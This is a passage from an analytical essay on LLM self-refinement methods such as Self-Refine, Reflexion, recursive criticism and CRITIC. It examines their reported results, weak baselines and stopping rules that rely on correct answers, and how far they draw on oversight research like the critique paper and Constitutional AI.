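| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Self-Refine reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the scores do not all measure the same thing. For conversation, the two scores are each side's share of a vote, so they add up to 100. GPT-4's gain of 49 points means the judge chose the refined reply about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. On the three tasks with an automatic measure (speeding up programs, solving maths problems and writing sentences with given words), the average gain is about 9 points, mostly from the sentence task.

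For the tasks that depend on taste, the judges were the researchers themselves, who did not know which method had produced which text, and GPT-4. The researchers compared 150 pairs for each of three tasks:

| Task | Preferred the refined text | Preferred the direct text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |
| Conversation | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |

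People preferred the refined texts, which is the best evidence that the gains are real. GPT-4's judgments deserve less weight. Its instructions for judging acronyms list pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive associations, which are four of the five criteria in the feedback prompt. The drafting prompt shows only titles and acronyms, so only the refined acronyms were written with these criteria in the prompts.

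The sentiment task shows how much a score can depend on what the judge rewards. The researchers ran an ordinary sentiment classifier over the reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had turned positive reviews negative 92% of the time without the loop and 93.6% with it. It had turned negative reviews positive 100% of the time either way. The first draft had already reversed the sentiment of nearly all the reviews, and the loop made them more extreme. One demonstration praises a review for being as negative as possible, then tells the model to make it even more negative.

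Scores mostly rose from round to round. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs made faster rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one rewrite, then to 27.9% and 28.8%, while the score for writing sentences with given words rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections that help less as the error shrinks. The analogy is loose, since the loop computes no gradient. They also suggest that the earlier drafts in the prompt show the model what not to write.

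On the sentiment task, scores rose about 3 points across the rounds, from 33.9 to 36.8, while the main results show gains of 22 to 32 points. The final scores roughly agree, but the starting scores differ widely. The two comparisons may define the first draft's score differently. If they don't, most of the advantage on this task existed before any rewriting.

#### Does the feedback matter?

Madaan and colleagues tested the feedback step by replacing the specific comments with generic ones, or by leaving them out and having the model rewrite without feedback.

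| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster programs (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing sentiment (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Saunders et al. and Bai et al. had run the same kind of control, and both found that the critique added little for large models. In Self-Refine, the value of feedback depends on the task. It clearly mattered for sentiment. For acronyms, the generic comment brought most of the benefit. For programs, the specific comment beat the generic one by 1.5 points on a set of 1,000, which is close to what chance could produce.

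The zero for sentiment is odd, because a model that only repeated its draft should still win a comparison occasionally. Whatever the cause, the result resembles a finding by Scheurer and colleagues that InstructGPT, when prompted to refine a summary without feedback, often returned it unchanged.

Another control tested whether the loop beats extra samples. ChatGPT wrote four independent answers, and human judges still preferred the refined answer to all four. This comparison is demanding because the refined answer has to beat every sample, not just an average one. But it also favours the loop, since four rounds take up to nine model calls, and the later calls are long. Nine samples would have been a fairer comparison.

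The program-speeding task has a tougher baseline. Madaan and colleagues write that Self-Refine outperforms the previous state of the art on all tasks, but their appendix lists a few-shot method from Madaan's earlier project on faster code that reached 38.3% by keeping the best of 32 attempts. Self-Refine with GPT-4 reached 36.0%, though with far fewer attempts.

#### Where the loop fails

The researchers read 70 cases by hand, 35 successes and 35 failures, from the code optimization and maths tasks. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6%, about two cases, failed because the model applied good feedback badly. A few months later, Olausson and colleagues reached the same conclusion about GPT-4's repairs to failed programs, finding that the weak step was explaining what went wrong.

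The model in Self-Refine doesn't simply follow its own feedback. In a third of its successes, the feedback was partly wrong but the rewrite was still better. On the conversation task, the model coped with bad feedback 60% of the time, but it ignored good feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%.

### Why mathematics hardly improved

Self-Refine's gains on maths were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. The model could not detect its own errors, because a tidy chain of reasoning looks much the same with or without a mistaken step. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

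ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems at the first attempt, so 25.2% of its answers were wrong. If the 94% covers the whole test set, the feedback flagged only 6% of the answers. Even if all of those answers were wrong, the feedback missed about three quarters of the mistakes (19.2 of 25.2 percentage points).

ChatGPT mostly wrote that things look good, although the prompt should have encouraged it to find errors. One demonstration in the prompt is a word problem about finding the price of one cup when twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than six plates at $6,000 each. The faulty program gives a cup the same price as a plate. It is followed by a statement that the code contains an error, a question about what the error is, and a piece-by-piece check. The first piece "looks good", but the second is wrong because the calculation must start from the total for the plates. The corrected program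 takes 6 × 6,000 − 1,200 = 34,800 and divides by 240 cups, which gives $145.

Madaan and colleagues then ran Welleck's test, in which the system checks each answer against the correct one and asks for a rewrite only when the model is wrong. The model therefore gets outside feedback on which answers are wrong, and its correct answers are never changed.

| Model | First attempt | Self-Refine | Rewriting only wrong answers |
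|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 64.1% | 68.9% |
| ChatGPT | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% |

On their poster, Madaan and colleagues conclude that the key problem is that mistakes are hard to spot. They call the test, in which the model is told that its answer is wrong, unrealistic but useful for finding the bottleneck. Even with this help, GPT-3.5 corrected only about 13% of its wrong answers and ChatGPT about 6%, which suggests that finding the faulty step and fixing it is also hard, as it was in self-debugging.

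By contrast, Self-Refine gained 9 to 30 points on the word-list task, where the model has to check which words from a list are missing from a sentence. Missing words are easy to find and add, and the loop worked best where finding the fault took the least reasoning.

### What Self-Refine's authors wrote about the oversight papers

The two versions of Self-Refine describe earlier work differently, and both get the oversight papers partly wrong.

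The first version of *Self-Refine*, from March 2023, listed the critique paper among the learned refiners and classed *Constitutional AI* with the methods based on reinforcement learning. It also stated that nobody had yet found prompted machine feedback beneficial.

The description of the critique paper is fair, since Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human critiques and rewrites. The label for *Constitutional AI* fits only its later reinforcement learning stage, not the critiques and revisions. The label may come from the paper's subtitle, *Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which refers to that later stage.

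The remark about prompted feedback was wrong when they made it. Anthropic's researchers had already prompted a model to criticise its own answers, and *Constitutional AI* lists among its contributions the finding that repeated critiques and revisions progressively reduce harmfulness. Saunders and colleagues had also found that critiques from a merely prompted InstructGPT were helpful to human readers, though this finding did not concern rewriting.

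By the second version the remark had gone. Madaan and colleagues now open their account of related work by saying that feedback in natural language, from people or machines, has been effective for refining outputs, and they cite both oversight papers in support. A paragraph later they make a new claim, that theirs is "the only method that generates feedback using an LLM on its *own* output" so that the same model can refine it. (An LLM is a large language model.)

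Taken literally, this sentence is false. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to answer, criticise and rewrite, and they report in their abstract that larger models can refine their own summaries using their own critiques. Their work counts despite the fine-tuning, because the sentence isn't limited to prompted models. *Constitutional AI* is an even plainer counterexample, because the model that wrote the harmful draft also criticised and revised it, guided by instructions and a few worked examples. It repeated this cycle four times, the maximum in Self-Refine's experiments.

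The sentence may have been meant more narrowly, since it follows a short list of recent systems, including Re3, that use a language model to generate feedback for general purposes, and "only" may mean only among those. It may also refer only to methods that improve an answer for a user, as opposed to producing training data or helping a human judge. Either claim would be defensible, but the paper makes neither, and a reader who took the sentence literally would conclude that the two closest precedents did not exist.

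That reader would not find a correction in the main text's comparison table. It lists the critique paper as a learned refiner, alongside PEER, *CodeRL* and Welleck's corrector, and omits *Constitutional AI*. It also marks the prompted refiners, including Re3 and Reflexion, as not iterative, although Reflexion works by making repeated attempts.

A longer table in the appendix gives earlier work more credit. It includes *Constitutional AI* and marks Re3 as iterative. It also records that the feedback in the critique paper is self-generated, which contradicts the claim a few pages earlier that Self-Refine is the only such method. But the table also has errors. It lists few-shot critique generation as the critique paper's main novelty, though the next column correctly notes that the critic was trained. It describes *Constitutional AI* as reinforcement learning on pairs of critiques and revisions,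 but Bai and colleagues discarded the critiques before training and used the revisions for supervised fine-tuning.

These look like the mistakes of people who knew the two papers from their abstracts and had not worked from them. A group that had copied constitutional revision would be unlikely to mistake it for a form of reinforcement learning. Deliberate concealment would explain the "only method" sentence, but it doesn't fit with the appendix.

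Self-Refine also lacks other traces of a debt to oversight research. None of its sixteen authors co-wrote either paper. Its prompts and data come from elsewhere, often from the group's own earlier projects. The maths prompts are from the paper with Neubig. The slow and fast programs, and the explanations that serve as model feedback, are from Madaan's work on code edits. The conversations are from a 2020 study of how to evaluate dialogue, which may also be the source of the long rubric of qualities such as "engaging" and "specific".

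Self-Refine discusses both papers as methods for refining text and does not mention the problem of supervising AI systems. It raises safety only in its limitations, where it notes that someone could use prompting to steer a model towards more toxic text and that its approach does not explicitly guard against this. Three months before Self-Refine, Bai and colleagues had used almost the same loop to make a model's answers less harmful.

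## How did chain-of-thought prompting and tool use lead to Reflexion and CRITIC?

Self-Refine came from researchers with a background in text editing. Reflexion and CRITIC came from research on models that write out their reasoning and then use it to act, search or run a program. Reflexion builds directly on ReAct, and neither its first nor its last version cites the critique paper or *Constitutional AI*. CRITIC cites both, but it draws on oversight research mainly to test whether a model can judge its own answers. The method that draws most clearly on oversight research is a less famous one from the same month as Reflexion, whose paper cites the critique paper and *Constitutional AI* as evidence that a model can find its own errors.

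### Reasoning in writing

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Their prompt contained a few problems with the reasoning written out before each answer, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning on a new problem. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question also got the model to reason, without any worked examples.

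Chain-of-thought prompting helps most when a question takes several steps. Gou and colleagues used it to write CRITIC's first drafts of answers to factual questions, and compared it with asking for a direct answer. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 gave exactly the expected answer 33.7% of the time with written reasoning and 23.2% without. On TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough, it scored 67.4% with reasoning and 68.3% without.

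Written reasoning also gave later researchers more to criticise than a bare answer, which is only right or wrong. A second prompt can ask the model to find the line where the reasoning goes wrong.

Chain-of-thought prompting has no such second prompt. A language model writes a text $y$ one piece at a time, and the probability of the whole text is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

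Every piece depends on the ones before it, and the model can't change $y_3$ after it has written $y_9$, so a mistake in $y_3$ becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The model can still write "no, that's wrong" and start again, but the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt go straight to the right answer, so they don't show it how.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) gives an example of an error in chain-of-thought reasoning. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The model has to find the family's total. The brother earns $10,000 and the mother $30,000, so the three together earn $45,000. With either kind of chain-of-thought prompt, the model reasoned most of the way and then gave the total as $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. The error came in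 the last line, and the model had no later step in which to check its work.

### Putting observations into the text

Two methods from 2022 let a language model receive outside information while it was generating text. Inner Monologue, by Wenlong Huang, Fei Xia and colleagues, extended an earlier robot planner called SayCan. SayCan chose each action by combining a language model's estimate of how much the action would help with a trained estimate of whether the robot could do it at that moment. Inner Monologue added feedback, so the planner could take account of what had happened since its last instruction. Kim and colleagues point out that Inner Monologue still needed a robot controller trained in advance to carry out the instructions.

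ReAct, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, alternates between written thoughts, actions such as a search, and observations, which are the results of those actions. The system adds each observation to the text so that the model can use it in its next thought. In the formula above, some of the $y_i$ therefore come from outside the model.

Shinn and colleagues print a failed ReAct run from AlfWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands and reads the replies. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent writes that mugs tend to be in drawers or on desks and shelves, and starts looking. At desk 1, the reply lists both a mug and a desk lamp. The agent takes the mug and writes that it now needs a lamp. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. At desk 2, the reply lists an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, but no lamp. The agent still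 writes that it has found a desk lamp, and tries twice to use it without success.

The text already contained the observation that the lamp was on desk 1, but the model wrote something that contradicted the latest reply. Observations can correct an agent only if the model uses them. ReAct also does not use failed attempts, because an agent that starts over begins with the same prompt.

### How Reflexion learns from a failed attempt

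Reflexion saves a written lesson from one attempt for use in the next. The first version, from 20 March 2023, describes the method as an autonomous agent with a memory. The last version, from October 2023, describes it as verbal reinforcement learning and gives each part a symbol.

On attempt $t$, an agent $M_a$ works on task $x$ with its memory $m_t$ in the prompt. It produces a trajectory $\tau_t$, the full record of its thoughts, actions and observations. An evaluator $M_e$ turns this record into a score $r_t$, often a bare success or failure. The model $M_r$ then reads the record and the score and writes a reflection $s_t$ about what went wrong and what to do differently. The reflection goes into memory, and the agent tries again:

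$$\tau_t = M_a(x, m_t), \quad r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \quad s_t = M_r(\tau_t, r_t, m_t), \quad m_{t+1} = m_t \cup \{s_t\}$$

The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. The memory holds only the latest reflections, usually one to three, to keep the prompt short.

In the household tasks, the agent can't edit actions it has already taken, so it starts each new attempt from its reflections and not from the old draft. In programming, the model receives its previous code, the test results and the reflection, along with an instruction to make the necessary changes, which is ordinary refinement.

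After the failure with the mug, the agent reflected that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The diagnosis was wrong, because the order had not caused the failure, but the location was useful. On the second attempt the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug first despite its own advice, then used the lamp and succeeded. Self-Refine had similar cases, in which partly wrong feedback still led to a better draft.

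### What Reflexion achieved

The two versions report different sets of results:

| Test | March 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 household tasks | 97% | 97% |
| HotPotQA with a search tool | 51% in the abstract, 54% in the results | 55% with GPT-3.5, 38% with ChatGPT, 51% with GPT-4 |
| HumanEval, Python programs | Not tested | 91% |
| WebShop, online shopping | No success | No clear gain |

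Reflexion's strongest result is on AlfWorld. The environment reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so Shinn and colleagues had the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same reply more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With reflection, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. The control was a plain ReAct agent that started over whenever the same rule fired, without writing a reflection. It stopped improving after about six attempts. Reflexion beat it by 22 points, so restarting can't explain the gain.

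The 97% figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. That measure suits a simulated kitchen, where failure does no harm and the environment resets. It is less informative for an agent that could delete the wrong file on its first try.

#### Who told the agent it had failed?

On HotPotQA, the system compared the agent's answer with the correct one, word for word, after each attempt and reported a match or a failure. The agent could keep trying until it had failed three times in a row. Shinn and colleagues write that Reflexion corrects mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer", and the answer itself never enters the prompt, but only someone who knows the answer can supply this signal. Someone who asks a chatbot a real question can't supply it because they don't know the answer.

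The signal also stops the loop as soon as an answer is correct, so scores cannot fall, however poor the reflections are. With GPT-4 and a search tool, the share of correct answers rose from 39% to 51%. When the agent received the relevant Wikipedia passages instead of searching for them, the share rose from 68% to 80%.

Shinn and colleagues ran a control here too. They let agents without reflection retry the questions they had missed, with some randomness in the sampling, and report that the agents never got one right on a later attempt. If so, the whole gain came from the reflections. But the result is surprising given what Gou and colleagues found on the same benchmark, though with different questions and settings. They sampled several fresh chain-of-thought answers from ChatGPT and kept the best one according to the correct answer, which raised exact matches from 32.7% to 42.0%.

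A separate comparison is more convincing. Showing the agent its previous attempt without a reflection also helped, and adding a reflection raised the score by another 8 points, or about eight of the 100 questions.

#### Tests that the model writes itself

For programming, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests so that Reflexion would not need the correct answer. The model proposed unit tests with chain-of-thought prompting, and the system discarded those with faulty syntax and used up to six of the rest to check whether the program had failed. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the Python problems in a single attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. On a new set of 40 hard problems from the contest site LeetCode, it solved 7.5% (three problems) without Reflexion and 15% (six) with it.

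Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP from 80.1% to 77.1% because the tests the model wrote for itself were too weak. Programs that passed all of these tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion stops revising when the tests pass, so with weak tests it can stop before the program is correct. Program repair has long had the same problem with "plausible patches", which pass the tests but are wrong. In Reflexion the problem was worse because the same model wrote both the program and the tests.

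Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the language Rust:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't tell whether its program was correct, and it broke some that were. Without reflection, the tests caught errors but the model's corrections didn't fix them. Each step in this table is a difference of four problems, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also differs from Chen and colleagues' results for self-debugging, where telling the model only whether its program passed the tests brought most of the gain on one task.

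#### The shopping test

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested their agent on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts, because it wasn't improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They attribute this to the shop's search engine, which handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent has to try very different queries. Its reflections didn't lead it to do so. In AlfWorld, by contrast, each reply lists the objects nearby, so the agent can see what it might try next.

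### Where Reflexion came from

All the evidence suggests that Reflexion grew out of ReAct. Shinn and colleagues ran ReAct as the agent inside their loop and reused its worked examples. By the last version of the paper, Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, two of ReAct's inventors, had joined as authors. So had Federico Cassano, who led the work on the tool that translated the programming problems into Rust. The last version credits the idea for its memory to a 2022 proposal by Ethan Brooks and colleagues to do policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure, using only prompts.

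The first version's reference list includes ReAct, Inner Monologue and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, but neither the critique paper nor *Constitutional AI*. The last version lists 31 works, including Self-Refine, self-debugging and the method of Kim and colleagues. It no longer lists Inner Monologue and still omits both oversight papers.

WebGPT is the nearest thing to a link between Reflexion and oversight research, because William Saunders, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on both WebGPT and the critique paper. But Shinn and colleagues cite WebGPT only as one of several examples of agents built on language models, so the citation isn't evidence that they got the idea of critiques from these researchers. The closing remarks in the last version of Reflexion do include one idea about oversight, that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check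 its intentions before it uses a tool. Shinn and colleagues mention this only as a possible use of the finished method and don't connect it with any earlier research.

### "Find problems with your answer"

Kim and colleagues published their method later in March 2023 and called it recursive criticism and improvement. Its two prompts are "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" and "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". On the question about Valerie's family, the critique was that the total should include everyone, and the improved answer was $45,000.

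They start from the premise that earlier work has demonstrated that language models can find errors in their own output, and they cite three papers for it: the critique paper, *Constitutional AI*, and *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a study led by Deep Ganguli. The first two belong to the oversight literature already described, and the third, like *Constitutional AI*, came from Anthropic. None of the other prompted methods of that spring relies so directly on this work for its premise. This wording is from the November 2023 version, and an earlier draft may have put it differently.

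Kim and colleagues say the critique paper aimed to speed up human evaluation, which is slightly inaccurate. Saunders and colleagues wanted people to notice more flaws, and their assisted labellers took slightly longer. So Kim and colleagues adopted the finding that models can criticise themselves but showed little interest in the purpose of the research. They also claim to be the first to show that such an open request for criticism improves a model's reasoning.

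#### The correct answer as a stopping rule

Kim and colleagues tried the two prompts on eight sets of reasoning problems with ChatGPT. They allowed at most two rounds, and stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. They disclose this, and an appendix gives the results without it:

| Problems | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | Loop without that signal |
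|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.0% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.5% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 86.6% | 94.5% | 83.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.6% | 68.1% | 46.1% |

A little algebra shows what the stopping rule does. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the loop corrects, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. With the signal, the final score is

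$$a + (1-a)f,$$

because right answers never go back to the model. Without the signal, it is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

The difference is $ab$. On GSM8K, the scores differ by 12.6 points, so $b$ is about 12.6 / 78.0, or 16%. When asked to find problems, the model changed roughly one in six correct answers to a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA, the same calculation gives about a third. These are estimates, because they assume that the model treats wrong answers the same way in both runs. The model could correct a fair number of its mistakes, since $f$ is about 34% on GSM8K. But it couldn't reliably leave correct answers alone, and the instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some.

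#### Clicking and typing

The method was mainly meant to operate a computer. It was tested on MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages with tasks such as ticking boxes or forwarding an email. The model first writes a plan, criticises it and improves it. Then, for each step, it proposes an action and revises it twice, once to fit the current page and once to put it into a format that the system can execute. In one task, the model had to reply to an email with the text "Vel id at.". It left out the full stop at first and restored it in the revision.

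Kim and colleagues call improvement explicit when it involves a written critique and implicit when it doesn't. Saunders and colleagues had earlier made the same distinction, calling the two kinds conditional and direct refinement. In the web tasks, most of the revision is direct.

With only two or three demonstrations per task, the agent beat the best supervised learning results on 55 tasks by 37 percentage points and the best reinforcement learning results by 27. It roughly matched systems that combined both methods and learned from far more data. Kim and colleagues then removed each stage in turn and found that all of them mattered about equally. But for the planning stage they removed the whole plan, so the experiment can't separate the value of critiquing the plan from the value of having one.

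The later paper *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) varies the number of critiques, reporting success rates on four easy tasks with zero, one or two rounds of explicit criticism and one to four implicit revisions. Clicking a button always succeeded without a critique, but succeeded 84–92% of the time with one. Clicking a link also got worse. Ticking checkboxes improved from 87–94% to 94–100%, and clicking in a dialog box always succeeded. The paper still recommends one critique and three implicit revisions as a default, with both adjusted for each task. The losses fit the reasoning results, since revision can't improve a plan that is already right but can make it worse.

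### Checking a draft with a search engine

If a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, it needs a better source of criticism. Google researchers Luyu Gao, Zhuyun Dai and colleagues built one in October 2022, five months before Reflexion. Their system, *RARR* ("Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision"), prompted a model to look for evidence about a finished text with Google Search and then revise the text accordingly. It needed no training for the task.

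According to *RARR*'s list of contributions, Gao, then a student researcher, designed the few-shot prompts and built the first prototype that ran on PaLM, a Google language model. Gao was also one of Self-Refine's sixteen authors, so one of them had prompted a model to revise a finished draft before *Constitutional AI* appeared, in a project about factual accuracy rather than supervising AI. This makes *RARR* another plausible influence on Self-Refine from outside oversight research, though Gao's work on both doesn't show how much he brought from one to the other.

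CRITIC (May 2023) widened the approach from facts to programs and offensive language. The model writes a draft $y_t$ and then examines it with the help of a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$. The tools change only the feedback step of the basic loop, which produces the critique:

$$fb_t = M(p,\, x,\, y_t;\, \mathcal{T})$$

If the critique finds the draft correct, the loop returns it. The tool depends on the task:

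- For factual questions, the model writes search queries and reads up to 400 characters from the top result. It considers whether the answer is plausible and whether it is true, and revises at most three times.
- For maths problems, it writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns the result or an error message, such as a complaint that a variable has no definition. It revises at most four times.
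- For offensive language, a Google service called Perspective API scores the text. The critique is a filled-in template, for example that the text has 39% toxicity of insult, and the model rewrites until the score drops below 10% or it has made four attempts.

These prompts include worked examples, written by hand in the style of ReAct. ReAct searches before it answers, whereas CRITIC has the model write a complete answer from memory and then look for evidence against it. On the three sets of factual questions, CRITIC outscored Gou's reproduction of ReAct by an average of 5.1 points with GPT-3.5 and 8.2 with ChatGPT. These scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the expected one.

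### CRITIC without its tools

To see what the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues ran CRITIC again without them. The model still criticised its drafts, but had to supply the evidence itself. The table shows ChatGPT's scores, with lower being better in the last row.

| Task | First draft | CRITIC | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
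| HotPotQA | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Chance of a toxic text among 25 samples | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, and their results on factual questions support this. ChatGPT gained an average of 7.7 points with a search engine and 2.3 without one, while GPT-3.5 gained 5.6 points with one and none without. This makes sense because a search engine supplies facts that the model may not have.

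In maths, the evidence is weaker than CRITIC's wording suggests. Without the interpreter, ChatGPT kept 4.5 points of its 5.7-point gain on GSM8K and 12 of its 14 points on TabMWP. GPT-3.5 without the interpreter fell 1.8 points below its first draft on GSM8K, but kept 20.3 of its 23 points on TabMWP. On SVAMP it got worse by 3.3 points with or without the tool. An interpreter can show that a program crashed or returned a negative number of apples, but not that the model misread the question.

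An analysis of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems supports this. ChatGPT's first programs got 363 wrong, 281 of them because of reasoning errors. CRITIC corrected 27% of the reasoning errors and 57% of the 61 cases in which the program had returned an absurd result. Overall, it corrected 117 wrong answers but made 41 right answers wrong, so even with a tool, new errors offset about a third of the corrections. The net gain was 76 problems, or 5.8% of the test set.

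CRITIC's toxicity result deserves the least weight, although it looks the most impressive. Scores from the Perspective API served as the critique, determined when rewriting stopped, and measured the final toxicity. If a text is rewritten until it passes a scorer's threshold, it will do well on that scorer. The version without the tool revised its texts without seeing those scores. Some of the trained systems in the comparison, including Welleck's corrector, had also learned from Perspective scores, so the comparison with them is reasonable. The experiment didn't test whether people would find the rewritten texts less offensive.

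Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with best-of-n on the factual questions. Both methods used the correct answers, CRITIC to revise only wrong answers and best-of-n to keep the best of several fresh ones. CRITIC scored an average of 4.5 points higher in exact matches with GPT-3.5 and 3.3 points higher with ChatGPT, although best-of-n did slightly better on TriviaQA with ChatGPT. With Meta's open Llama 2 models, CRITIC's advantage mostly disappeared, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.5 points higher on TriviaQA with best-of-n. CRITIC also read web pages that best-of-n never used, so the comparison can't show what the critique added to the search.

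### What CRITIC took from oversight research

Gou and colleagues say they were inspired by everyday habits, psychological work on tool use and critical thinking, and fact-checking in journalism. None of them worked on the critique paper or *Constitutional AI*. They collected their results from OpenAI's models between January and April 2023, and Kim and colleagues collected theirs between January and March. Both groups had begun experiments before Reflexion or Self-Refine came out, so a common earlier source is more likely than imitation.

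The February 2024 version of *CRITIC* cites Saunders and colleagues to support the claims that language models can augment human intellect and that a model's feedback on itself falls short of human feedback. It also cites them as an example of costly training on human annotations and as a source for best-of-n. It presents *Constitutional AI* mostly as a training method. A table of related work lists *Constitutional AI* twice, once as reinforcement learning from AI feedback and once, in the same row as Reflexion and Self-Refine, as a method that needs no training. The second label fits only its loop of critique and revision.

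Gou and colleagues borrowed more substantially in an experiment on whether ChatGPT can judge its own answers, which used Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false question with ten worked examples. On HotPotQA, the model's verdicts were right 54% of the time. On TriviaQA they were right 83.8% of the time, but calling every answer correct would have been right 86.4% of the time. With a search engine, the figures rose to 76.5% and 88.2%. Gou and colleagues explain the failures by the gap between generating, discriminating and critiquing, using Saunders and colleagues' name for it. The shared name is good evidence of influence, but the experiment borrowed a way to measure self-criticism and a reason to distrust it, and the loop itself did not depend on either.

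They also cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, a central text on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. They cite it in their list of limitations to support the caution that verbal judgments may not suit every kind of output.

An appendix to the same version goes further, stating that self-correction with feedback in words "started at" the critique paper and *Constitutional AI* and extended from there to Reflexion, Self-Refine and self-debugging. This is roughly the order of publication, if *RARR* and the program repair systems don't count, but it fails as an account of influence on Reflexion, which cited neither paper in March or in October. The appendix also discusses studies from October 2023, so at least part of it was written months after CRITIC first appeared.

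## Did these methods depend on models trained with human feedback?

The loops that worked on code did not depend on models trained with human feedback, and the evidence for the other loops is mixed. Most of the methods ran mainly on models that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained with RLHF, and a loop that needs such a model builds indirectly on alignment research. But self-debugging also worked on a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

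RLHF came partly out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three co-authors published its modern form in 2017, when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. By the end of 2018, each of the three had co-written a proposal for debate, iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to make InstructGPT follow written instructions. Its developers presented this as progress on alignment and took their goal of building a model that acts as its user intends from Leike's 2018 proposal. Leike, Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on both InstructGPT and the critique paper.

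There are other ways to teach a model to follow instructions. In 2021, Victor Sanh and colleagues did it by recasting existing datasets as prompts, without collecting any human preferences. So a loop that works on RLHF-trained models might need one of three things:

- scale, meaning a large enough model;
- instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses;
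- RLHF itself.

### The models behind the loops

"GPT-3.5" means text-davinci-003 in Self-Refine but gpt-3.5-turbo in the self-debugging paper. Self-Refine calls gpt-3.5-turbo "ChatGPT". The table uses OpenAI's own names.

| Model | Training beyond predicting text | Loops that ran on it |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | None | Self-debugging; Self-Refine on code |
| StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters | None | Self-debugging |
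| text-davinci-003 | Instruction tuning, then RLHF | Self-Refine, Reflexion, CRITIC |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | RLHF | Self-Refine, self-debugging, Reflexion, CRITIC, the method of Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | Self-Refine, self-debugging, Reflexion |
| Anthropic's helpful model | RLHF for helpfulness | Constitutional revision |
| Llama 2 | Meta released versions with and without RLHF | CRITIC |
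| Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuning on conversations | Self-Refine, which failed |

The important model is code-davinci-002, which *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes as a descendant of GPT-3 trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of public source code, and as the base of the GPT-3.5 series. A Microsoft Learn support answer, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, repeats OpenAI's model index and also calls code-davinci-002 a base model.

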